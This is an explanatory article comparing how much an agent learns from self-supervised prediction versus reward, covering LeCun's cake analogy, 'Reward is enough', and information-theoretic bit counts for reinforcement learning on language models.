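# Self-supervised learning versus reinforcement learning: how much of what an agent learns comes from reward

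## What the two sides claim

Self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning are two ways to train an artificial agent, a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them. In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict one part of its data from another, such as the next frame of a video from the frames before it, or a missing word from the rest of its sentence. The data already contain the right answers, so nobody has to label the data or score the results. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward, a single number that measures how well it is doing. Both differ from supervised learning, where people supply the answer for every example, such as the words "polar bear" for a photograph of one.

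Many of the strongest AI systems are now trained with both self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about which of the two produces their abilities. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent about twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that systems learn mostly through prediction and that reward only refines the result. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at the Google laboratory DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, hold that the pursuit of reward can drive all learning. The same question arises for animals and people, who also receive constant sensory input but only occasional reward or punishment.

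### A robot, a camera and a door

A wheeled robot with an arm and a camera might be trained to open a closed door. Its designers give it a reward of 1 if it opens the door and 0 if it doesn't. This is an outcome reward, which comes once, at the end of a complete attempt, called a rollout. If a rollout lasts five minutes and the camera takes thirty frames a second, the robot receives 9,000 images and one reward.

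A robot can learn a lot from camera images alone. To predict the next frame well, a model has to capture that walls stay still, that a chair hides the part of the wall behind it, and that the hidden part comes back into view when the camera moves. If people walk in and out, the model can also learn that doors turn about one edge and that the handle sits near the other. The robot doesn't need to act to learn this, so it could learn from someone else's video.

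By acting, the robot learns what its actions do, which is hard to learn by watching alone. When it turns left, the whole image slides to the right. When it pushes the wall, nothing happens. If it pulls the door handle without pressing it down, the door rattles and stays shut, but if it presses first and then pulls, the door moves. A model that learns these regularities is called a world model. It predicts what the agent will observe next, given the present state and an action. Its training target is still only the next image, so training requires no reward. A robot with a good enough world model could work out how to open the door before it had received any reward for doing so.

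The robot learns from the reward that doors matter, since nothing in the video marks an open door as better than an overturned chair. From the reward it can learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come from a given state, which is higher when the gripper is around the handle than when it is in the far corner. It can also improve its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it chooses its actions. Policy gradient methods, a common way to do this, make the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely and those in badly rewarded attempts less likely. This works once some attempts succeed. Until then, every attempt scores 0, whether the robot spent its five minutes fumbling at the handle or facing the wall, so the scores don't show which actions to make more likely. Researchers call the probability that one attempt succeeds the pass rate, and the probability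 that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. An untrained robot's pass rate may be so close to zero that pass@k stays near zero for any practical k.

The robot's designers can combine the two kinds of learning in sequence or at the same time. In the first case, they train the predictor on hours of video, a large stage called pretraining, and bring in the reward afterwards. Language models are built this way. Their pretraining consists mainly of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a great mass of text. It may be followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and RL. In the second case, the designers train on both objectives at once, adding the prediction of the next image to the reward objective as an auxiliary loss.

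### The case for prediction

At NIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. Unsupervised learning covers any method that finds patterns in data without labels. By February 2019 he had replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), and the comparison has kept that form since.

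The joke rests on a count of information in bits, where one bit is the information gained from learning the result of a fair coin toss. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) gave "pure" RL a few bits for some samples, since the machine predicts one number that arrives only occasionally. He gave supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample and self-supervised learning millions, with the prediction of future video frames as his example. These figures are orders of magnitude from a lecture slide, without a derivation. The count matters to him because a large network has an enormous number of adjustable weights, and the data has to determine them. Synced reports his rule that the number of samples a large machine needs depends on how much information it has to predict, so a machine that has to predict more can be larger.

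LeCun also argues from how people learn. A teenager learns to drive with about twenty hours of practice, and infants come to expect, mostly by looking and with very little interaction at first, that unsupported objects will fall. RL, by contrast, needs "insane amounts of trials" (LeCun, 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*). He attributes the gap to the model of the world that the teenager already has at the first lesson.

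LeCun's own design for an agent still includes a form of reward, because a hard-wired module computes the agent's "discomfort" and a trainable critic learns to predict future discomfort. He notes that this critic is equivalent to a critic in RL, which makes it a value function with the sign reversed. To act, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, simulates the results with its world model, adjusts the sequence until the predicted discomfort is low, carries out the first step or two and then plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control. The door robot would register discomfort for as long as the door stayed shut, and would use its world model to find a way to reduce it before moving its arm. In 2024 LeCun advised his audience to abandon RL in favour of such planning, and to use RL only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome.

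Five years before the cake analogy, Burfoot (2011) made most of this case in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*. He observed that people live mainly on a "hedonic plateau", neither ecstatic nor miserable, where the reward signal hardly changes and so can teach very little, while the senses keep delivering complex information. He also described a robot rewarded for fetching coffee. Until it first succeeds, it has no guidance and may spend a long time attempting handstands. Its designer will be tempted to add small rewards for standing, walking and grasping the cup. Adding them takes a great deal of work, much of which the designer has to discard if the robot is to mow lawns instead, and it doesn't improve the robot's vision.

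Burfoot thought that reward could not explain how an agent learns to see, and he illustrated this with an imaginary rabbit named Pedro. Pedro has eaten leaves all his life without harm. One day he eats an unfamiliar leaf with a hooked shape and wavy edges, and nearly dies. To survive, he must recognise that leaf after a single encounter, so his visual system must already register hooks and waves. Burfoot argued that reward could not have trained it to do so, because until that day Pedro would have received just as much reward if he had perceived each leaf only as a "thin green thing on a bush". He proposed that the visual system learned by predicting the sensory stream instead. He concluded that the brain has an "oracular" learning system that predicts and an "executive" one that uses the predictions to get reward.

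The story is weaker evidence than Burfoot wanted. He stipulates that leaf shape had never mattered before, but in a real wood tough and tender leaves look different, so a hungry rabbit has some reason to notice shape. Evolution could also have given the rabbit its ability to tell shapes apart. Before the decade ended, agents trained only on the score of Atari video games had learned aspects of object recognition, which contradicted his blunter claim that reward "cannot plausibly" drive perceptual learning. Silver and his co-authors later used this example to argue for the other side. Burfoot's point about preparation still holds. A learner that predicts everything keeps not only the distinctions that have led to reward so far, as a learner that depends on reward alone does, but also those that have never led to reward and may later. This is a large advantage when the learner has only one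 experience to learn from.

Researchers at DeepMind responded to LeCun's cake with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, to make the point that an agent can have many reward signals. At NIPS 2017 Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed their picture and supported the point with a method, Hindsight Experience Replay, which Synced describes. After a failed attempt, the method treats whatever happened as the goal. If the door robot knocks over a bin, the attempt counts as a success at knocking over bins, so the robot learns from attempts that would otherwise earn no reward. This is a good answer to the complaint that rewards are sparse, but a more awkward answer to LeCun, because the method computes the extra rewards from what the robot observed, which is part of the cake in his analogy.

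### The case for reward

Silver summarised his position as "AI = RL" on a slide in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton gave the full argument in *Reward is enough* (2021), where they proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

"Reward Is Enough" first gives the example of a squirrel that wants to be less hungry. The squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. It doesn't need separate training in perception or memory, because the environment is so complicated that anything good at reducing hunger in it will have those abilities. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need a comparable range of abilities, including persuading small children to make less mess.

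Silver and colleagues claim that a simple reward that specifies none of the abilities will produce them all, and that many different rewards will produce much the same ones. They say explicitly that this is stronger than the trivial claim that a designer can get any behaviour by writing a reward for it. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. If it pursues this goal far enough, it will need to classify pebbles, understand tides, recruit human helpers and perhaps found a pebble-collecting corporation.

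"Reward is enough" argues that the abilities LeCun credits to prediction also develop in the service of reward. On perception, it points out that the danger of mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether one is walking or swimming, and that turning the head to look takes time and energy. A standard image classifier accounts for neither. An agent that sees for the sake of reward will spend its limited capacity on the distinctions that matter to it, so a robot rewarded for opening doors would learn to see handles in detail and could leave the carpet vague. On knowledge, the paper accepts that some must be innate, because a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had time to learn. But a human child may be born among polar bears or among lions, and no brain could hold in advance everything it might need, so a reward-seeking agent in a rich world has to learn. Prediction is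 one of the things such an agent does to gain reward, since better forecasts make for better plans.

They also argue that prediction is not enough without reward, because it contains no principle for choosing actions. An agent that perfectly predicted the room could tell what pressing the handle would do, but would have no reason to press it. They argue that recorded data would not be enough either, however much of it there was. For example, many films of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

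The obvious reply is that this argument concerns what reward could produce, not how quickly or in how many attempts. If opening doors well requires good eyesight, then the best door-opening policy includes good eyesight, and in that sense the reward is enough. But a robot acting at random may not find that policy in a week, or before its motors wear out.

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee on sample efficiency, the amount of experience an agent needs. They only conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will become intelligent in practice. They respond to the worry that the reward signal carries too little information to learn from by arguing that an effective agent may use other signals to help it maximize reward. It can learn a value function, whose estimates change from moment to moment and so give feedback even while the reward is zero. It can also learn to predict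 its observations and plan with the predictions, or watch other agents.

This answer concedes a lot. If a reward-seeking agent may spend nearly all its training predicting images, as long as it does so to get reward, then LeCun's agent with its discomfort module satisfies the hypothesis. Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that its defenders repeat it when they should offer specific evidence. I think this criticism of the hypothesis is close to right, since it is hard to name an intelligent agent that would refute it. The criticism applies less to the conjecture, which anyone can test by putting an RL agent in a rich environment and seeing what it learns and how long it takes. *Scalar reward is not enough* objects instead to the use of a single number, and proposes a vector of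 rewards, one for each objective. That dispute is about how to express goals, and doesn't settle how much an agent learns from them.

### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned the argument into a research programme. They argue that language models trained on human text can reach a competent human level across many tasks, but that new theorems and technologies are by definition not in that text, and that the supply of good text is running out. They therefore propose that future agents learn mainly from data they generate by acting, in a stream that runs for months or years instead of in short conversations.

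Rewards in this programme come from measured consequences. At present, an expert often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, and an agent trained on such judgements cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would instead have a health assistant, for example, learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep. The user would still set the goal, such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network would combine the relevant measurements into a single reward. The network would then be corrected according to how satisfied the user was.

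Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It began with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more. The example supports the claim that an agent can go beyond its human data. It supports the claim about reward less clearly, because an agent's experience includes everything it observes after it acts, and it can learn from all of that by prediction. Silver and Sutton themselves want agents to have a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, such as how a user's sleep will change after a recommendation to join a gym. A reader could accept nearly everything they say about experience and still agree with LeCun that only a small part of what an agent learns comes from reward.

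Both sides now have companies. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his start-up AMI Labs has raised 1.03 billion dollars to build world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In July he was still arguing that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. By late April 2026 it had raised 1.1 billion dollars at a valuation of 5.1 billion without an established commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company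 plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. These sums show that investors believe in the two men, but they are not evidence about how agents learn.

### Where the boundary blurs

The two kinds of learning are harder to tell apart in a working system than in a definition. Take the value function. In its usual form it estimates

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\,]$$

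where $s$ is the present state, $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards at the coming steps, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over what might happen. Temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton developed in the 1980s, trains this estimate without waiting for the end of the attempt. After each step the agent compares its old estimate $v(s)$ with $r_1 + \gamma v(s')$, the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state $s'$, and moves the old estimate a little towards that sum.

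Nothing in this procedure requires $r$ to be a reward, and *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) applies it to other signals. If $r$ is the reading of a bump sensor, the same update learns to predict how much bumping lies ahead. If $r$ is the reading of a light sensor, it learns to predict brightness. Horde consists of a large number of these learners, called demons, all running at once on a mobile robot with many sensors. Each demon has its own signal to add up and its own policy to learn about, so it can learn what would happen if the robot drove straight ahead even while the robot is doing something else. Some demons only predict, and others learn behaviour that maximises their signal.

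A demon that predicts bumps is doing self-supervised learning by the definition given at the start, since it predicts one part of the robot's data from another. But it learns with a textbook RL algorithm, so the two sides can't be separated by algorithm. A better test is whether the number the model learns from measures success at the task or just records something that happened. Even this test is a little imprecise, because Silver and colleagues define a reward as a "special scalar observation", which makes it another number arriving from outside. It is special because the agent tries to increase it as well as predict it.

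World models are also hard to assign to one side. LeCun lists model-based RL, in which an agent uses a world model to learn or to plan for reward, among the uses of self-supervised learning. Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and add that it may adapt by any means. Their definition would make LeCun's entire agent an RL system whenever it learns from its own attempts. If the door robot learns a world model from a hundred hours of moving about and then opens the door on its third rewarded attempt, each side can claim the success. It is more useful to consider each part of the robot separately. The weights of its world model came from predicting images, and its preference for open doors came from the reward.

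### Three claims inside one picture

In LeCun's analogy, reward is the cherry on the cake. A cherry is small, adds little to the meal and goes on last, so the analogy suggests three claims about reward: that it supplies few of the bits an agent learns from, that it contributes little to what the agent can do, and that it should come at the end of training. These claims are separate, and different evidence bears on each, though people on both sides tend to argue as if all three must be true or all false.

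Information theory can measure how many bits reward carries, and the answer depends on the task. A robot that gets one outcome reward per attempt receives less information from reward than one that gets a graded score at every frame, which was DeepMind's point with its many cherries. The comparison also depends on which bits of the sensory data are counted. Raw video contains millions of bits about carpet texture and flickering light that LeCun does not want a model to learn. He objects to models that must predict every detail of an image and prefers a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the future that can leave out irrelevant details.

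How much reward contributes to an agent's abilities depends on what the agent could do without it. A few bits of reward can make a large difference. If the door robot has an excellent world model but wanders because it has no goal, telling it once that the open door is what counts may raise its pass rate from almost zero to almost one. The same few bits would change very little in a robot with no world model. Burfoot argued that the executive system stays unsophisticated because the reward signal contains little information. That may be so, but the inference needs separate support. Theorems can supply some of it by showing how many attempts an agent needs with and without certain kinds of prior knowledge. Animal studies can show what a creature has learned before it receives any reward. The most direct evidence comes from controlled experiments in which researchers train otherwise identical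 agents with and without the reward, or with and without the prediction, and from measurements of how far RL changes an existing network.

A practical question is when to introduce reward during training. LeCun puts self-supervised pretraining before the RL phase, and the door example shows the advantage: a robot that already understands handles will succeed by chance much sooner. The argument for introducing reward early is that an agent's goals determine what it sees. A robot with no interest in the door may never go near the handle, and then its video contains nothing about handles to predict. Silver and colleagues make a related point when they argue that acting online lets an agent find and fix the most urgent gaps in its knowledge. To settle this, researchers need to compare agents that get the reward early, late or throughout, with the same amount of data and computing power. The record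 of large systems is weaker evidence about order than it seems, because companies also choose a sequence for its cost, and because huge quantities of text were available before anyone had a good reward to use.

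## Counting the bits in rewards and in observations

LeCun gave no derivation for his figures of a few bits for reward and millions for video. For language models, the bits can be calculated with two short formulas. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, uses them to argue that RL gives a model very little to learn from for most of its training.

### An answer compared with a verdict

In information theory, learning that an event happened yields $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability one gave it beforehand. The result of a fair coin toss yields 1 bit. Any particular result of two tosses has probability 1/4 and yields 2 bits, since the bits from independent events add. An event that was certain to happen yields none.

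Patel applies this to a model that has to complete the phrase "The sky is". In pretraining, the text reveals the next token, "blue". If the model gave "blue" a probability of $p$, it gains $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is a lot if $p$ was small. In RL, the model picks a token itself and learns only whether it picked the right one. It tries "halcyon" and gets 0, tries "serendipity" and gets 0, and may go on like this through a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The probability $p$ is now also the pass rate. A success yields $-\log_2 p$ bits and happens with probability $p$. A failure yields $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits and happens the rest of the time. The average is

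$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is the entropy of the verdict.

| Probability of the right answer, $p$ | Bits from the revealed answer, $-\log_2 p$ | Average bits from a right-or-wrong reward, $H(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9/10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The top row describes an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. For this model, the answer yields about 90,000 times as many bits as the reward. The two columns are equal at $p = 0.5$, where the reward reaches its maximum of 1 bit. At $p = 0.9$, the reward appears to yield about three times as many bits as the answer.

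The information also arrives unevenly, which the averages in the last column don't show. At a pass rate of 1/100,000, a success provides 16.6 bits, but the model needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A batch without a success gives a policy gradient almost no signal, and in a batch with one success, that attempt dominates the update. Patel points out that such erratic updates are themselves bad for training.

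He also argues that the range where reward works well is smaller than the table suggests. He plots the pass rate on a logarithmic scale because he assumes each tenfold improvement takes the same amount of computing, and on that scale the good range covers only a small part of training, at the end. The scaling laws he cites don't support this assumption. They describe a model's average prediction error, not its pass rate, and they are power laws. If the pass rate did grow as a power of computing, each tenfold improvement would multiply the total computing used by the same factor instead of adding the same amount, and the last improvement would usually take more computing than all the earlier ones combined. Patel's conclusion about the start of training still holds without the plot, because an untrained model's pass rate on a hard task is near zero, where an outcome reward provides almost no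 information.

### Why reward doesn't win above even odds

The bottom row of the table compares the gain from one outcome with an average over outcomes. The model gains 0.15 bits from the text when the answer it gives the highest probability is right. One time in ten another answer is right, and the model gains much more. The 0.47 bits for reward are already an average over successes and failures, so the fair comparison is with the average gain over all the answers the text might contain.

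If there are only two possible answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, that average is 0.47 bits, the same as for the reward, because learning that one answer is wrong reveals that the other is right. If the model instead assigns 0.9 to one token and 0.01 to each of ten others, the revealed answer yields 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 6.6 bits otherwise, or 0.80 on average. To get a reward, the model has to sample a token from its own probabilities. Nine times in ten it samples the most likely token, and the reward yields 0.47 bits on average. Otherwise it samples an unlikely token, which is almost certainly wrong, and the reward yields 0.08 bits on average. Overall, the reward yields an average of 0.43 bits, about half of what the answer yields.

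The result holds for every pass rate. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a tutorial on information in RL, state the theorem behind it, the data-processing inequality. In its simplest form, if one quantity fully determines another, the second can't contain more information about anything than the first. Here the model's token $A$ and the true answer $Y$ together determine the reward $R$. The model draws $A$ before it sees the answer, so $A$ adds no information of its own. Therefore

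$$I(\theta; R \mid A) \le I(\theta; Y)$$

where $\theta$ is whatever the model is supposed to learn, and $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A right-or-wrong reward can equal the answer, as it does with two options, but on average it can't beat it.

The proof assumes that the task has one right answer and that somebody can supply it. The first assumption fails for programming problems, which many different programs can solve. If the model's program looks nothing like the reference solution, reading the reference may not show whether the program works, but running the tests will. The reward can then contain information that the reference solution lacks. The second assumption fails for a theorem that nobody has proved, because there is no answer to reveal. These cases matter most to Silver and Sutton, who want agents to go beyond what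 people already know.

### What a sample costs

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it receives its one reward, so the comparison must include the computing each attempt takes as well as the bits it yields. Patel multiplies bits per sample by samples per unit of computing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated this product in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He concluded that RL gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does.

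For pretraining, Ord starts with the size of the vocabulary. Picking one token from 50,000 or 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most one token can yield on average. A model that has learned how common each token is gains about 11 bits per token. Once it also uses the preceding text, most tokens become fairly predictable, and Ord puts the gain at about 3 bits per token for most of training.

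For RL, Ord uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 whose developers described its training in unusual detail. It generated about 12,000 tokens per math competition problem, and a May 2025 update generated about 23,000. Ord rounds down to 10,000.

A 10,000-token rollout with one right-or-wrong reward therefore yields at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. The same length of ordinary text yields about 30,000 bits. If the model solves only one problem in a hundred, the reward yields 0.08 bits on average, and the ratio of text bits to reward bits grows from 30,000 to about 370,000. Ord guesses that an agent writes a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour and a half, which makes the ratio 3 million if the reward yields a full bit. The low end of his range would fit rollouts of a few hundred tokens.

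A model also uses hardware less efficiently when it writes a rollout than when it processes the same number of tokens of existing text, because it can process existing text in parallel but has to write a rollout one token at a time. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher who published a reply to Patel and Ord in July 2026, agrees with them on this point and adds that rollouts are now often hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

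Ord checks his figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. He assumes it has about $10^{12}$ weights, which take up about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens of text, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match is weak support for his figure, because the memory a weight takes up doesn't show how much learned information it holds. Direct measurements of the information stored in a network are better evidence.

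### Synapses and seconds

Geoffrey Hinton (2005) applied this argument to evolution in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, long before reasoning models existed. He asked whether people owe their ability to see to a few million generations of natural selection or to a few hundred million seconds of looking. Fitness is a single number, like reward, so evolution gets little information from each life. Hinton bet that evolution's main contribution was a learning algorithm, which then receives millions of bits a second through the senses.

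A year later Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, made the same point about artificial networks. Each training example constrains a network's weights by the number of bits needed to specify what the network must produce, so learning to generate images constrains the weights more than learning to label them. Their network for handwritten digits had about 1.7 million weights. One of ten labels takes 3.3 bits, so the labels for the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, supply about 200,000 bits, or roughly one bit for every eight weights. With 784 pixels per image, the images could supply up to 47 million bits even if every pixel were only black or white, though the true figure is much lower because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

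Hinton then did this calculation for a human life in a Reddit question-and-answer session, reposted as *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016). KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) dates the session to November 2014. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons whose strengths change with learning, and a person lives for about $10^9$ seconds, so fixing the strength of every synapse would take about $10^5$ constraints a second. Hinton argued that only perception, including the sense of one's own body, can supply that many, so most learning must be unsupervised. Even one bit of reward every second for a whole life would provide only one bit for every 100,000 synapses.

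The argument is weak where it assumes that experience has to set every synapse, and Hinton himself has given a good reason to doubt this. In an interview on AIhub, he counts each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one point, as a training example. A lifetime has perhaps 10 billion fixations, which leaves 10,000 synapses or more per example. At that ratio, a network for MNIST would need about half a billion weights, and he reports that such a network works. Many settings of its weights give the right answers, and training only has to find one of them. The number of synapses therefore measures only how much a brain could store. Perception could supply enough information to fill that capacity and reward couldn't, but Hinton's calculation doesn't show that a brain has to learn that much.

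### Noise and relevance

The formula $-\log_2 p$ measures surprise, and a learner can be surprised without learning anything. Patel's example is the sentence "Bob's favorite color is". The next word depends on Bob, so no amount of training makes it predictable, but the model still adjusts its weights towards whatever somebody happened to write. Lu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about how the world works, which data can remove, from randomness that would remain even if the agent knew everything about how the world works. In their notation the average surprise splits into two parts:

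$$H(Y) = I(\theta; Y) + H(Y \mid \theta)$$

On the right, $I(\theta; Y)$ is the part the model can learn from and $H(Y \mid \theta)$ is noise. Patel notes that most of the surprise is noise by the end of pretraining, so 3 bits per token overstates what a model learns late in training. But even if 99% of the surprise were noise, 10,000 tokens of text would still yield 300 useful bits, compared with at most one from the reward.

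Counting bits ignores how relevant they are, which is a bigger problem than noise. Lu and colleagues quote Howard's 1966 example that losing all one's money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. Ord makes the same point about training text, much of which is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Whether an attempt succeeded, by contrast, almost always matters to the task. Patel also defends reward, arguing that a textbook may explain how to solve a problem but rarely contains the sequence of false starts and corrections that a model needs to go through, and that RL can train that sequence directly.

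Millidge bases his reply on this difference in relevance. He was puzzled that RL often improves a language model markedly within ten training steps, which would be far too few for pretraining. If each step used 1,000 rollouts, ten steps would supply at most 10,000 bits, as much as a few pages of text. He attributes the improvement to the signal-to-noise ratio. Next-token prediction trains a model on everything in the text, and if the aim is to solve a certain kind of problem, most of those bits are irrelevant and obscure the useful ones. The reward has few bits, but they all concern success. If the pretrained model is already close to solving the task, a small, well-aimed change is enough.

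He supports this by observing that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than policy gradients, even though it trains the model on every token. He concludes that the advantage of policy gradients comes from the objective and not from the data. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so apart from any outside material quoted in them, they add only information about which rollouts succeeded, which the reward already contains. When rewards are 1 or 0, the simplest policy gradient makes the same update as one step of fine-tuning on the successes, because it multiplies each rollout's update by its reward. Any advantage of the usual policy gradients must come from something else they do, such as making failed attempts less likely.

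The reward bit also contains noise. A rollout may fail because the model left out the box around a correct answer, as Millidge mentions, and another may succeed by luck. With one reward at the end, the update makes every token in a successful rollout more likely, including the thousands that had nothing to do with the success. Only averaging over many rollouts removes that noise. Millidge concedes in a footnote that the signal may vary a lot between rollouts, and he calls the whole essay speculative and offers no measurements. He is probably right that relevance makes up for some of the missing bits, but only experiments can determine how much.

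He agrees with Patel and Ord on the count itself. He accepts that reward could never teach a model a language from scratch and that RL works on language models because pretraining has already brought them close. He explains "mid-training" the same way. In this stage, developers continue next-token prediction on text that resembles the coming tasks, which raises the chance that some rollouts succeed and leaves less for the model to learn from reward.

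Ord instead explains RL's success by how narrow it is. A model trained to predict all kinds of text learns about fashion and Ming dynasty politics as well as programming, whether or not its developers wanted it to. Reward can take an agent far beyond human ability in one area but may bring little improvement elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing agents as a precedent. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another, and a program that beat every human at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. Those agents had no pretraining, so they are a poor guide to language models. Millidge expects the same pattern for a different reason. He argues that pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only seems to because predicting text involves such a huge variety of tasks.

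### Getting more from reward

A single right-or-wrong reward yields at most 1 bit per attempt. Designers can get more from rewards, for example by keeping the pass rate near one half. Patel uses this to explain why ordering tasks from easy to hard often decides whether RL works but makes little difference to pretraining. It also explains much of the success of self-play, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself. An equally strong opponent keeps the odds close to even, so each game yields nearly a full bit. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained partly in this way and found a move that astonished experts. But a full bit per game is still very little, since a game of Go lasts a couple of hundred moves, and Patel adds that AlphaGo took a great deal of computing for its time.

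Designers can also replace the single verdict with a finer score. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory yield up to 32 bits per rollout, though he doubts a model could use more than a few of them. Another option is to reward intermediate steps with a process reward model, a second network that scores each stage of the reasoning and might give a failed attempt credit for a good start. Patel cites DeepSeek's account of why such intermediate rewards have been hard to make work for language models.

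If the door robot received a graded score at every frame and each score yielded one bit, a five-minute attempt would supply 9,000 bits of reward instead of at most one. The robot's 9,000 images would still supply more, but the ratio would be modest if most of each image can be predicted from the one before.

A value function gives the agent feedback before a rollout ends. The agent computes it from data it already has, so by the data-processing inequality it can't create information. But those data include observations as well as rewards. When the door robot learns that pressing the handle loosens the door, and that a loosened door leads to reward, the first link comes from its observations. An agent with a value function or a world model can therefore learn far more from an attempt than the one bit in the outcome.

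The bound $H(p)$ therefore applies to agents that learn only from outcome reward. This is close to how developers now train language models to reason, but it is far from all of RL. Patel ends with the example of an entrepreneur who starts a second company after learning an enormous amount from her first. She learned from everything she saw while running the first company, and hardly any of what she learned came from whether it succeeded or failed.

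### The bits worth having

If most observed bits are useless and reward provides too few, an agent ought to choose which observations to learn from. Lu and colleagues work out which ones by treating the environment as unknown and asking how many bits it would take to identify it completely. For an environment as rich as the physical world, that number is immense or infinite, so an agent curious about everything may spend its lifetime collecting useless facts. They cite a "noisy TV" experiment, in which a curious agent attended to complex but irrelevant patterns and learned anything useful much more slowly.

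Their remedy is a learning target, written $\chi$, which is a limited piece of knowledge about the environment $\mathcal{E}$. It might be a good policy, or just the name of an action that is good enough. A good target takes few bits to learn, and an agent that has learned it should lose little reward compared with the best possible policy. They call this loss regret. Their main theorem bounds the regret of an agent over $T$ steps. Provided that the agent's uncertainty about the target never grows, and counting only immediate information,

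$$\text{Regret}(\text{agent}) \le \sqrt{I(\chi;\mathcal{E}) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Gamma_t} \; + \; \text{Regret}(\text{target})$$

Here $I(\chi;\mathcal{E})$ is the number of bits the agent must get from the environment to learn the target. $\Gamma_t$ measures how much reward the agent gives up for information at step $t$. It is the square of the reward the agent expects to lose by trying something out, relative to following the target policy, divided by the bits it gains about the target. The last term is the reward the agent will keep losing because the target is not perfect. A less ambitious target lowers the number of bits but raises this last term, so the designer has to balance the two.

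A row of slot machines shows how large the saving can be. With a billion machines, identifying the best one can take 30 bits. If the agent instead settles for the first machine whose average payout is close enough to the best, and one machine in a hundred qualifies, Lu and colleagues' formula gives at most 8.1 bits, however many machines there are. The saving requires good machines to be reasonably common. If only one machine pays out, the agent can't do better than try them all. The untrained model that has to find "blue" by guessing is in this situation. It needs only 16.6 bits, but it gets 0.00018 bits per guess, which works out to about 92,000 guesses, roughly the size of the vocabulary.

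In Lu and colleagues' framework, reward helps determine which information an agent keeps, a role that a bit count doesn't measure. They describe DQN, a DeepMind agent that learned Atari games from the screen. The images may contain an enormous amount of information about the game, but DQN is meant to retain only what bears on the value of each action.

But Lu and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a reward function, a rule for scoring whatever it observes, and is uncertain only about the environment. Many agents have no such rule. A robot that has never opened the door has no reason yet to treat handles as relevant. Like Burfoot's rabbit, it does better if it learns more than its past rewards would justify, as long as it has room to store what it learns.

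### A ceiling on what reward can teach

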